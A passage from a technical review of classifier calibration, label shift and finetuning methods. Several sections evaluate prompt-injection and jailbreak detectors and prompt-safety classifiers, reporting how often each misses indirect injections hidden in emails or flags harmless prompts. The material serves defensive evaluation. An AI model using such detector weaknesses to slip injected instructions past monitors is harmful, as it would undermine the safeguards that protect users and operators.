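Fei and colleagues therefore proposed domain-context calibration, which replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts and averages the results over 20 samples of typical length. They compared the two methods on three sets of tweets labelled for hate, irony and offensive language. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average macro-F1 was 56.0 before calibration, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration. Domain-context calibration still adjusts the labels to have equal scores on its reference texts, so it too suits roughly balanced classes.

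Long labels need a further correction. A model's probability for a label of several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) that Llama 3.1 8B chose short topic names such as "Health" and "Sports" too often for this reason. The same effect could raise the FPR of an abuse filter whose labels are "abusive" and "not abusive", because "not abusive" is longer.

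The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. If a model gives the first token of a two-token label a probability of 0.25 and the second a probability of 0.99 given the first, the product is 0.25 but the geometric mean is 0.50. This bias made Llama start to over-predict "Business & Finance". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take the geometric mean and then divide it by its value on empty inputs. With five examples in the prompt, their method beat the next best by about 7 to 9 points of macro-F1, averaged over eight datasets, but it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on two datasets with few classes. Contextual calibration without the geometric mean overcorrected so badly that its F1 was close to zero on some datasets.

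Iqbal and colleagues tried content-free calibration on current models. It made all the zero-shot models worse on financial news and hate speech, where their macro-F1 scores dropped by between 7.6 and 27.0 points. On their other three datasets, it changed macro-F1 by at most 2.7 points, with one exception. A likely reason is that "N/A" really is neutral as financial news and harmless as a social-media post. A good model therefore gives those labels high probability, and dividing by that probability penalises the neutral and harmless classes on every real text. Jev makes this worse by returning probabilities of exactly zero for some labels. The implicit prior avoids the problem because it comes from real inputs, and a later section explains how to use it for correction.

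### Rewording the instruction

The wording of the instruction can change a zero-shot classifier's error rates more than any of these corrections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether prompts were malicious. It tested four versions of the instruction on 10,054 prompts, some harmless and some with indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails. The table adds the accuracy and precision that the paper's error rates imply.

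| Instruction | TPR | FPR | Accuracy, 50% attacks | Accuracy, 5% attacks | Precision, 5% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% | 55% | 94% | 29% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 62% | 96% | 71% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 71% | 94% | 41% |
| Gives the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 87% | 82% | 21% |

Changing the prompt from the basic instruction to the security-analyst role raised the TPR from 11% to 93% and the FPR from 1.4% to 18.9% in the same model. Much of this looks like a lower threshold, because the judge became more likely to flag any input. The analyst version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from one dataset. But merely mentioning indirect injection raised the TPR and lowered the FPR, which a change of threshold cannot do. That instruction gave the judge more information about what to look for.

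The accuracy columns show how a benchmark's label mix can affect the choice of instruction for a model that never trained on it. A developer who compares the four instructions on a balanced benchmark will choose the security-analyst instruction, which is right 87% of the time. If 5% of live prompts are attacks, that instruction is the least accurate of the four, and nearly four in five of its flags are wrong. The instruction that mentions indirect injection would then be the most accurate, though it misses three quarters of the attacks and is barely more accurate than a program that flags nothing.

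This judge outputs its verdict as text, so each instruction gives one fixed pair of false positive and false negative rates. A developer who can see the probabilities of the label words could keep the better instruction and adjust the threshold separately.

Fomin also tested two finetuned detectors, ProtectAI and Deepset, on a larger collection of 105,000 prompts. Their results differed about as much as the judge's did under different instructions.

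| Classifier | TPR, indirect injections | TPR, jailbreaks | TPR, harmful requests | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, finetuned | 8.0% | 73.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset, finetuned | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic instruction | 7.1% | 60.0% | 85.8% | 4.4% |

On indirect injections, the prompted judge and ProtectAI had almost the same error rates. The comparison is not entirely fair to the finetuned detectors, because they were designed to find prompt injections rather than harmful requests in general, and because Fomin had to flatten conversations into plain text for them, which may not match their training data. Even so, the results don't support the idea that finetuned detectors always flag too much, since Deepset does but ProtectAI mostly misses attacks.

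### In which sense a prompted model is steadier

Under pure label shift, a prompted model's error rates are no steadier than a finetuned model's. Having no training prior removes one possible cause of a high FPR, but the model's own bias toward the positive label can be as large as the one a training prior would introduce. On Visa's transactions, nine in ten of which were negative, Gemini 2.5 Pro's median score was 0.965, or log-odds of 3.3. Training on balanced data and deploying at 5% prevalence produces a log-odds offset of 2.9.

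The case for the prompted model is stronger when the texts change. It cannot have learned which words happened to mark the positives in a developer's training set, so its error rates may change less between the benchmark and deployment. But it has associations from pretraining, such as GPT-J's association of certain tweets' vocabulary with hate, and these can also cause false positives on new kinds of negatives. With the same basic instruction, Fomin's judge flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts in the smaller test and 4.4% in the larger one.

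This mechanism gives some reason to call zero-shot models "steadier" if that means they change less, but not if it means they raise fewer false alarms. A developer can calculate a finetuned model's training prior from its training data, but has to measure a prompted model's lean toward one label on inputs from the deployment, and measure it again whenever the instruction or the model changes.

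## Experiments in which only the label mix changes

Label shift does not change the TPR or FPR of any fixed classifier, whether finetuned or only prompted. But it can change accuracy, precision and calibration, more for some models than others. To measure those changes, researchers vary the label mix of a test set without altering its texts.

### Resampling a labelled test set

The abuse filter's benchmark has 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless messages. To imitate a stream with 5% abuse, a researcher can draw 100 abusive and 1,900 harmless messages at random with replacement, so some harmless messages appear more than once. Within each class, the messages come from the same pool as before, so $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same apart from chance variation. In live traffic, new topics and new users might arrive together with the new label mix, making it hard to tell which of them changed the results.

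Each model has to score each message only once. The researcher can then use the saved scores to try thousands of label mixes, comparing every model on the same messages.

This method cannot reveal an increase in a model's FPR, because it holds the error rates fixed by design. Repeated messages add no information either: 1,900 draws from 1,000 harmless messages estimate the FPR no better than the 1,000 messages do. What the method can show is how strongly a model's overall results depend on the mix. If a model gets a share $r_y$ of class $y$ right, its expected accuracy under a new label mix $q$ is

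$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_y q(y)\,r_y.$$

Changing only the label mix raises or lowers a model's accuracy if the model is much better at some classes than at others, but has no effect if it is equally good at every class.

Another design resamples the training data and keeps the test set fixed. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trains three-class classifiers on sets with different label mixes and tests them all on the same 2,000 cases. This measures the effect of the training prior, whereas resampling the test set measures how a finished model behaves when the label mix changes.

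### A zero-shot decision model and a finetuned encoder

Iqbal and colleagues ran the most thorough test-set experiment. They used five public datasets: requests to a virtual assistant (150 classes), requests to a home assistant (64), question types (6), financial news (3) and hate speech (3). For the two sets of requests, the models chose from a group of only 18 to 22 classes that always included the correct one.

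They compared seven systems. Five were used zero-shot: the typed decision models Jev, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, and the two Qwen3.5 models from which Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B were made. The other two, the fully finetuned encoder DeBERTa-v3-large and a simple classifier that gives a weight to each word and pair of words, learned each task from its full training set.

For each experiment they drew a random label mix $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to one:

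$$q \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha L\,p_{\text{train}}),$$

where $L$ is the number of classes and $p_{\text{train}}$ is the label mix of the training data. The draws average out to the training mix, and a smaller $\alpha$ spreads them more widely. In the financial news data, about 59% of sentences are neutral. The formula gives that share a standard deviation of 9 percentage points at $\alpha = 10$, 25 points at $\alpha = 1$ and 43 points at $\alpha = 0.1$, where many of the resampled test sets consist almost entirely of one class.

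Their main measure was calibration error. They sorted cases into 15 bins by the probability of the chosen label, took the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Resampling raises this error by up to 1.4 points even when the mix does not change, so they subtracted the error on a resample with the original mix.

They chose 35 statistical tests before the final runs. Twenty compared Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B with their base models, ten compared Jev with DeBERTa under label shift, and five evaluated a correction method. The comparisons under shift used 50 label mixes drawn at $\alpha = 1$. Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one dataset, financial news, where the difference was 1.7 percentage points.

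Even that result is shaky. Iqbal and colleagues disclose that they had used the financial news test set to check their code before they finalized the tests. They later repeated the comparison with five other sets of 50 mixes and got differences from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Averaged over 2,000 mixes, the difference was 0.4 points on financial news and zero on hate speech. The largest average difference on any dataset was 1.0 point, on question types.

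The 35 tests did not include the strong shift at $\alpha = 0.1$. The table gives each model's calibration error at the original mix, followed by the average increase under the strong shift, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Jev, zero-shot | DeBERTa, finetuned | Word-count classifier, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | 0.7 + 0.5 | 1.3 + 0.2 | 1.5 + 1.1 |
| Home assistant | 3.6 + 1.5 | 3.0 + 1.0 | 9.8 + 1.4 |
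| Question types | 4.2 + 2.4 | 2.1 + 0.4 | 7.1 + 1.4 |
| Financial news | 9.5 + 0.8 | 11.1 + 0.1 | 16.7 + 0.0 |
| Hate speech | 27.9 + 2.5 | 14.1 + 0.7 | 6.9 + 3.3 |

Jev's error grew more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets, contrary to the view that zero-shot models are steadier. Training on the task doesn't explain the difference, because the word-count classifier was also trained and its error grew more than Jev's on two of the five. The zero-shot models also differed from each other. On financial news, a strong shift in the label mix added 4.8 points to Tev1-4B's error and 0.3 to Qwen3.5-9B's. On the home-assistant requests, Qwen3.5-9B's error grew slightly less than DeBERTa's.

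For most of these models, the error at the original mix was much larger than the error the shift added. A developer who wants trustworthy probabilities for hate speech would gain more by fixing Jev's initial error of 28 points than by correcting the 2.5 points that strong shift adds.

### Why the averages look so small

The averages are small partly because the sampled label mixes centre on the original mix, so increases and decreases in calibration error tend to cancel. An overconfident model's calibration error is roughly its confidence minus its accuracy, so it falls when a mix contains more of the classes the model recognises well and rises when it contains fewer. Individual mixes moved the difference between Jev and DeBERTa by several points in either direction, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points on financial news and 7.4 on hate speech.

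A deployed classifier is used on one label mix at a time, and if positives are rarer than in the benchmark, the shift always goes in the same direction, so the spread across mixes is more informative than the average. Iqbal and colleagues also measured this spread when software accepts only decisions above a certain confidence, a common use of scores. They set each model's threshold to accept 80% of the development cases, then counted errors among the accepted decisions under 200 mixes at $\alpha = 1$. The results on financial news follow.

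| Model | Average increase in error rate | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, finetuned | 0.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Word-count classifier, trained | 0.1 points | 17.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, zero-shot | 0.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Jev, zero-shot | 0.4 points | 12.4 points |
| Nimble-9B, zero-shot | 2.3 points | 33.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, zero-shot | 2.1 points | 34.7 points |

DeBERTa was again the steadiest. It also made fewer errors at the original mix, where 7.9% of its accepted decisions were wrong, compared with 20.5% of Jev's.

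### How an adapter changed the errors without any shift

Nimble-9B is sensitive to the label mix because of errors that it also makes at the original mix. On the unshifted financial news test, it labelled about half of the neutral sentences favourable, far more than Qwen3.5-9B did. The two models differ only in the LoRA adapter, and Iqbal and colleagues gave them identical prompts.

The error rates below are calculated from their counts, with "favourable" as the positive class and everything else as negative. The last three rows show the models' accuracy at other label mixes, calculated from the share of each class they classified correctly and assuming that the ratio of favourable to unfavourable sentences stays the same.

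| | Qwen3.5-9B | Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 88% | 96% |
| FPR | 23% | 42% |
| Over-prediction ratio | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy, 10% neutral | 86% | 90% |
| Accuracy, 58% neutral (the test set) | 74% | 61% |
| Accuracy, 90% neutral | 67% | 42% |

Nimble-9B is the better model when few sentences are neutral, but it is much worse than the other model when most are. Its accuracy would fall from 90% to 42% because the 90% neutral mix contains more neutral sentences, the kind it gets wrong. It would still treat each kind of sentence exactly as before, though a researcher who saw only the fall in accuracy might conclude that label shift had made it worse at classifying them.

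This is good evidence that a LoRA adapter can raise a model's FPR. The macro-F1 loss persisted when Iqbal and colleagues changed the prompt format and when they used higher numerical precision. But it is not evidence about training on a benchmark with too many positives, because the adapter was trained on general synthetic decisions instead of labelled financial news. Adapters also don't always do harm, since the same adapter lowered the calibration error on both sets of assistant requests.

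Iqbal and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the tasks themselves. A Qwen3.5-4B adapted with only 100 labelled examples beat Jev by 8.5 points of macro-F1 on financial news and 7.0 on hate speech. They tested these adapters only at the original label mix, so the study cannot show whether task-specific LoRA is more or less sensitive to label shift than full finetuning.

### Changing the topic shares or changing the task

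*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) does test LoRA-tuned models under label shift. It used two Qwen3 models as classifiers, first zero-shot and then after LoRA tuning on four tasks, including AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. For label shift, it resampled AG News to imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. This ratio is normally the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. To change the domain, it used tasks that the models had not trained on, such as sorting customers' banking questions and tweets about finance.

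| Accuracy on | 0.6B, zero-shot | 0.6B, LoRA | 4B, zero-shot | 4B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four training tasks | 73.3% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| AG News, ratio 10 | 81.7% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| AG News, ratio 100 | 78.0% | 89.0% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Banking questions, 77 classes | 18.4% | 19.2% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Finance tweets, 20 classes | 27.6% | 38.2% | 60.2% | 59.5% |

Saeed and colleagues conclude that changing the class shares did not reduce accuracy, while changing the domain reduced it severely. The claim about class shares is not quite right, because both versions of the larger model scored lower at a ratio of 100 than on the training tasks. The comparison is also unsuitable, because the first row averages four tasks and, as they note, AG News is easier than that average. They do not report accuracy on AG News at its original mix.

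Comparing the two AG News rows avoids this problem. When the ratio rose from 10 to 100, accuracy fell by 3.7 and 6.0 points for the zero-shot models and by 1.1 and 3.9 points for the LoRA-tuned ones. Each test had 300 stories, so only the 6.0-point drop is clearly larger than sampling noise. At a ratio of 100, the rarest topic can have at most two or three of those stories, so overall accuracy is almost no guide to how well the models handle rare classes. Still, there is no sign in these results that tuning made the models more sensitive to the label mix.

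The drop on new domains is far too large to be noise, but the new tasks also had many more classes. Choosing among 77 kinds of banking question is harder than choosing among four news topics, even for a model that handles both subjects equally well. Changing the task clearly caused a larger drop than changing the topic shares, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of having more classes.

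### Vulnerable code, balanced and imbalanced

Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, provide a binary comparison, which is closer to the problem of false positives. They tested detectors of vulnerable functions in seven programming languages on two datasets. Half of the functions were vulnerable in the first dataset and 17% in the second, where the training data had the same skew.

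They compared fully finetuned code models, such as CodeBERT, with larger language models used zero-shot or after instruction tuning. For the open models, instruction tuning meant training LoRA adapters on prompts with the correct answers. The table shows some of their results, all for prompts without examples, and adds the over-prediction ratio on the imbalanced test.

| Model | TPR / FPR, balanced | TPR / FPR, imbalanced | Over-prediction ratio, imbalanced |
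|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, finetuned | 100% / 97% | 45% / 12% | 1.0 |
| UniXcoder, finetuned | 89% / 73% | 48% / 12% | 1.1 |
| CodeT5P, finetuned | 95% / 75% | 29% / 3% | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 62% / 65% | 62% / 50% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 50% / 50% | 48% / 46% | 2.7 |
| Code Llama 7B, zero-shot | 92% / 95% | 4% / 11% | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned | 51% / 42% | 13% / 0.8% | 0.2 |
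| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 53% / 50% | 16% / 16% | 0.9 |
| Code Llama 7B, tuned | 51% / 55% | 89% / 84% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, tuned | 46% / 29% | 8% / 0.06% | 0.1 |

On the imbalanced test, none of the three finetuned code models flagged far too many functions, while two of the three zero-shot models flagged about three times too many. This contradicts the simple claim that finetuned models over-predict when positives are rare and prompted models do not. But the finetuned models had trained on a mix that was 17% vulnerable, so the mismatch that the claim is about did not arise. Their TPR and FPR were lower, as expected with a lower training prior.

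The two datasets differ in more than their label mix, though. The negatives in the balanced dataset are repaired versions of vulnerable functions, often nearly identical to the originals. For the imbalanced dataset, Shu and colleagues added functions from the projects' version histories that no security-related change had touched. Most of these probably look less like vulnerable code than the repaired functions do.

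GPT-3.5 Turbo's zero-shot results show the effect of the new negatives. The model was not trained between the two tests, and its TPR stayed at 62%, but its FPR fell from 65% to 50%, which label shift cannot cause. The finetuned models may have benefited from both the easier negatives and the new training mix, and their results cannot separate the two effects. The published AUC values don't help, because they match the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, and so describe a single threshold rather than the whole ranking.

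Some of the other zero-shot results are hard to believe. Code Llama's TPR fell from 92% to 4%, and GPT-4o's from 36% to 15%. Each test contained 1,019 vulnerable functions and each complete dataset contained 10,133, apparently from the same collection, so the same model with the same prompt should find about the same share in both tests. Shu and colleagues do not explain the drops, which could come from a difference in the prompt or in how they read the models' answers.

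The training prior alone also doesn't explain the balanced results. The three finetuned models had trained on data in which half the functions were vulnerable, yet they flagged between 81% and 99% of the test functions. A model that had learned only the label mix would have flagged about half. Nor does the prior explain why Code Llama's FPR rose from 55% to 84% under tuning, even though it learned from data with fewer vulnerable functions.

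### Rare positives

None of the three studies supports the idea that zero-shot models withstand a change in the label mix better than finetuned ones. Only one isolates label shift and compares a zero-shot model with a fully finetuned one on the same cases, and its finetuned encoder was at least as steady. But no study tests the situation that usually prompts the complaint, in which a developer finetunes a binary classifier on balanced data and deploys it where 1% to 5% of cases are positive. Iqbal and colleagues used between 3 and 150 classes and reported calibration instead of false positives, Saeed and colleagues used four topics, and Shu and colleagues tested no share of positives below 17%.

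If the share of vulnerable functions fell from 17% to 1% and both models' error rates stayed the same, UniXcoder's precision would fall from 45% to 4%, and the tuned GPT-4o's from 97% to about 59%. The 59% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three false positives among 5,032 sound functions. Allowing for sampling noise, the precision could be anywhere from about 33% to 87%. The tuned GPT-4o would still miss 92% of the vulnerable functions.

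A direct test would finetune one model on versions of a dataset with, for example, 50%, 20% and 5% positives, then compare each finetuned model with the zero-shot model on the same large set of ordinary negatives. Iqbal and colleagues have published every model's probabilities for every test case, so anyone could run part of this test for hate speech by merging the other two classes and resampling the test cases to 1% hate speech. Measuring the effect of the training mix would still require new finetuning runs.

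## Full finetuning, low-rank adapters and zero-shot prompting on data from other sources

Deployment usually changes the texts as well as the label mix, and the change in texts can raise a fixed classifier's FPR. Many developers expect LoRA to limit this increase because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, and expect zero-shot prompting to avoid it. Researchers can test both expectations by training on data from one source and testing on data from others.

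### Why adapters might hold up better

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gives an early version of the argument for adapters. Prompt tuning trains only a short sequence of vectors, which the model reads before each text as if they were words. For a T5 model with 11 billion weights, 20,480 trainable numbers per task could be enough. The vectors capture the task, and the model's general knowledge of language stays unchanged. At the largest size, prompt tuning matched full finetuning on familiar data and did better on data from other domains.

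LoRA acts deeper in the model, adding to the weights inside its layers. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compares it with full finetuning on Llama 2 7B, measuring forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, the average was 0.51 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.41 with full finetuning. But the LoRA model also learned less, scoring 0.42 on a programming test, compared with 0.50 for full finetuning. LoRA at rank 256 matched full finetuning on programming and still forgot less. In mathematics, full finetuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

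LoRA therefore forgets less partly because it learns less, but perhaps not only for that reason. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, though it warned that this isn't guaranteed. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In its experiments, a low enough rate always produced a fully finetuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

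Forgetting is also a different problem from false positives. A filter produces false positives when its new weights respond to the wrong features, and an adapter has more than enough capacity to learn such features. Suppose one row of LoRA's matrix $A$ responds to the word "kill", and the matching column of $B$ pushes the hidden state towards "unsafe". This shortcut uses only one of the adapter's ranks. The frozen weights still hold whatever the model had learned about killing a computer process, but a strong enough push from the adapter outweighs it.

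### A controlled test on prompt safety

Alderete and colleagues designed their October 2026 study to isolate the effect of LoRA. They used two Ettin models, an encoder and a decoder, each with 400 million parameters and pretrained on the same data. They trained both to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones in a single pass over 29,095 human-labelled examples from the Aegis 2.0 dataset.

The decoder answered through a classification head, with a written verdict, or with a written verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder used only a classification head. Alderete and colleagues trained each of these four set-ups with LoRA and, separately, with full finetuning. They trained each version 15 times with different random seeds, except for the two versions with reasons, which have nine usable runs each. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any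 new weights. For reference, they also prompted Ministral 3 8B Instruct without training it.

They tested every model on 1,709 unused Aegis prompts and on three other collections. They took 15,000 synthetic prompts from WildJailbreak, many rewritten to disguise the request. ToxicChat has 10,165 prompts from real users. They also took 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench and 15,000 harmless ones that look harmful, such as a request for a film scene about a scientist's hypothetical experiments.

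| Test | Trained 400M models | Prompted 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, balanced accuracy | 78.0–84.6% | 76.8–78.9% |
| WildJailbreak, balanced accuracy | 54.5–69.6% | 73.2–77.9% |
| ToxicChat, balanced accuracy | 75.4–86.3% | 78.3–84.0% |
| OR-Bench, FPR on harmless prompts | 27.1–66.0% | 2.0–2.6% |
| OR-Bench, TPR on toxic prompts | 72.4–93.0% | 93.1–94.7% |

The ranges for the 8B model cover three ways of reading its answer. The model caught at least as many toxic prompts as any trained model, so its low FPR did not come from labeling every prompt non-toxic.

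A developer with only the Aegis test results would have chosen the fully finetuned encoder, which had the highest balanced accuracy. That encoder flagged 27% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, about ten times as many as the prompted model. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so 27% is not an estimate of the encoder's FPR on ordinary traffic. On ToxicChat, the only one of the three collections with real users' prompts, the trained and prompted models scored about the same.

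### Did LoRA raise fewer false alarms?

The next table compares LoRA and full finetuning on the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Each FPR is an average over seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals calculated from those figures.

| Model and output | LoRA | Full finetuning | LoRA minus full, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, head | 61.7% (15.5) | 53.3% (15.0) | +8.4 (−3 to 20) |
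| Decoder, verdict | 66.0% (15.3) | 45.7% (18.5) | +20.3 (8 to 33) |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 29.1% (14.5) | 34.2% (12.9) | −5.1 (−19 to 9) |
| Encoder, head | 37.9% (19.6) | 27.1% (8.8) | +10.8 (−1 to 22) |

LoRA had the higher FPR in three of the four pairs, although only the difference for the written verdict is clearly larger than chance. In the fourth pair LoRA had the lower FPR, but the difference is well within the noise. So LoRA did not produce fewer false positives than full finetuning, and may have produced more.

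Balanced accuracy did not consistently fall less under LoRA than under full finetuning, either. Between Aegis and WildJailbreak, the decoder with a head lost 23.5 points under LoRA and 24.3 under full finetuning, while the encoder lost 18.8 and 15.0. Rewriting the Aegis prompts in capital letters, which does not change their meaning, also gave mixed results. The encoder lost 13.5 points under LoRA and 9.4 under full finetuning, but the decoder with a head lost 17.5 and 23.1.

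The learning rate may explain some of LoRA's extra false alarms. Alderete and colleagues took their learning rates from Biderman and colleagues, and a later search showed that LoRA's was too high for the encoder. At a quarter of that rate, the LoRA encoder's balanced accuracy on Aegis rose from 82.6% to 84.4%, matching full finetuning, and its standard deviation between seeds fell from 2.0 points to 0.7. The OR-Bench figures come from the original rates. A better-tuned adapter might therefore flag fewer harmless prompts, but it would outperform full finetuning only if the improvement were larger than on Aegis.

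The FPR of the LoRA encoders varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points. This reflects real differences between training runs, because with 15,000 prompts the sampling noise in each FPR is under half a point. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, about a third of LoRA encoders trained this way would flag either less than 18% or more than 57% of these prompts. On Aegis the same encoders differed by only a couple of points, so two runs can score about equally well on the benchmark and still flag very different shares of unfamiliar harmless prompts.

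### Can a new threshold repair the damage?

A high FPR can mean that all the scores are too high, which a higher threshold fixes. It can also mean that the model scores many harmless prompts above harmful ones, and then any threshold high enough to stop the false positives also misses many harmful prompts. ROC-AUC helps tell these cases apart because it depends only on how the scores rank the prompts. The table gives ROC-AUC for the prompted 8B model, scored by its label-word probabilities, and for the four models with a classification head.

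| Test | Prompted 8B | Decoder, LoRA | Decoder, full | Encoder, LoRA | Encoder, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.560 | 0.597 | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.899 | 0.925 |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.869 | 0.918 |

On Aegis, the trained models ranked prompts at least as well as the 8B model did. On the other three collections, every trained model ranked prompts worse than the 8B model, and on WildJailbreak the LoRA decoder was not far above chance. Changing the threshold cannot close these gaps because it does not change the ranking.

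ROC-AUC is an average over all thresholds, though, and a model with a lower average can still be better at the one threshold a developer needs. Alderete and colleagues therefore also set each trained model's threshold so that it caught as large a share of unsafe prompts as the 8B model's written verdicts. The trained models then flagged 30% to 87% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 2.65% for the 8B model, and 20% to 50% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 4.85%. The best trained model, the fully finetuned encoder, did slightly worse on OR-Bench than at its default threshold because it had to flag more prompts to match the 8B model's recall.

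The ToxicChat results show why this second check is useful. At matched recall, the fully finetuned encoder flagged 4.4% of harmless prompts and the 8B model flagged 6.9%, even though the encoder had a lower ROC-AUC. But some of the 8B model's errors were answers that named neither label. With those prompts excluded and recall matched again, the 8B model's FPR was 3.9% and the encoder's was 6.4%.

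By contrast, the machine-text detector that Shen and colleagues tested still ranked texts from new domains well, and a new threshold could have removed many of its false positives.

The training label mix cannot explain the poor ranking. Unsafe prompts made up 59.1% of the training prompts because the released dataset includes a file that repeats thousands of them. Alderete and colleagues note that this may have added to the false alarms. But by the formula for the training prior, correcting for balanced data would only raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.59 and would not change the order of the prompts. Learned shortcuts are a more likely cause of the poor ranking, though the study did not look for specific ones.

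The trained models ranked some data slightly better than the 8B model did. On 15,140 forum prompts, their ROC-AUC was 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the 8B model. The task was to recognise jailbreak templates, whether or not their content was harmful. About a third of those prompts also appear in the Aegis training data, which may have helped the trained models.

### Training the model to give a reason

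Training the LoRA decoder to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict produced the largest reduction in false alarms. It flagged 29.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, down from 66.0% when it was trained to write only the verdict. Its TPR on the toxic prompts rose from 81.8% to 88.4%, so it was not simply flagging fewer prompts of both kinds.

Ministral 3 8B generated the reasons in the training data from each prompt and its human label. For example, the reason it gave for a safe question about local traffic was that the user wanted information for planning a journey. At test time the decoder outputs its verdict before its reason, so the reason cannot affect the verdict. Training on the reasons can therefore help only by changing the weights.

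To find out which part of the reasons helped, Alderete and colleagues replaced them with other sentences.

| What followed the verdict in training | FPR on harmless OR-Bench prompts | Balanced accuracy on Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 58.1% | 78.2% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 44.3% | 80.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 40.7% | 81.1% |
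| The reason written for that prompt | 29.1% | 82.7% |

Part of the improvement may come from the model having to work out what the user wants before it can write a fitting reason, whereas it can learn a verdict from a few alarming words. This can't explain all of the improvement, because reasons taken from other prompts, which were unrelated to the request, still produced 22 of the 37 points.

The decoder learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, and the sentence then contributed almost nothing to the loss. But the decoder could never predict the mismatched reasons and kept adjusting to them until training ended. Alderete and colleagues suggest that LoRA may depend on this continuing signal more than full finetuning does. It is unclear why the signal would make a filter less likely to flag harmless prompts.

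Adding reasons lowered the fully finetuned decoder's FPR from 45.7% to 34.2%, but this change could be due to differences between seeds. The size of the LoRA decoder's improvement is also uncertain, because its verdict-only version was trained at too high a learning rate. At half that rate, the verdict-only version's balanced accuracy on Aegis was 1.7 points higher, and its FPR on OR-Bench might have been lower too. Even with reasons, the LoRA decoder flagged about 11 times as many harmless prompts as the 8B model.

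### What the model could do before training

The comparison with the 8B model does not isolate the effect of finetuning. That model is about 20 times larger than the Ettin models, comes from another family, and may have been pretrained on the test collections. Any of these differences could explain why it did so well on those collections.

Prompting the Ettin models would have been a fairer comparison, but they could barely do the task without training. The untrained encoder flagged 1.5% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, fewer than the 8B model, and 1.2% of the toxic ones. Finetuning raised its FPR by at least 25 points but also let it catch around 90% of the toxic prompts. The study does not show what finetuning would do to a model that already classifies well.

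*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* offers some evidence on that question because it tested the same models before and after full finetuning. The models graded other models' answers from 1 to 5. The training data and one of the tests, RECON, came from similar machine-generated collections, while people had scored the answers in the other test, FLASK. The table shows the English results for two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. Correlation measures how closely a model's grades rise and fall with the reference grades, and mean squared error measures how far apart the two sets of grades are.

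| Model and test | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, finetuned | Error, zero-shot | Error, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RECON | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| 8B, FLASK | 0.30 | 0.39 | 3.16 | 3.84 |
| 70B, RECON | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 70B, FLASK | 0.59 | 0.44 | 1.48 | 3.02 |

Finetuning helped both models on test data similar to their training data. On FLASK, it raised the small model's correlation but lowered the large one's, and the same happened in Spanish and Basque. The large model was already a fair judge before finetuning, and training on a different kind of data made it worse, whereas the small model had little ability to lose.

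The small model's English results also resemble a threshold problem. After finetuning, its grades correlated better with the human grades but were further from them in value, which rescaling could partly correct. The large model's grades correlated less well with the human grades after finetuning. They also clustered at the maximum score of 5, more so after each pass through the training data. If a developer used a grade of 5 to approve answers, this shift would produce more false approvals. The study did not train LoRA versions, so it cannot show whether an adapter would have prevented this.

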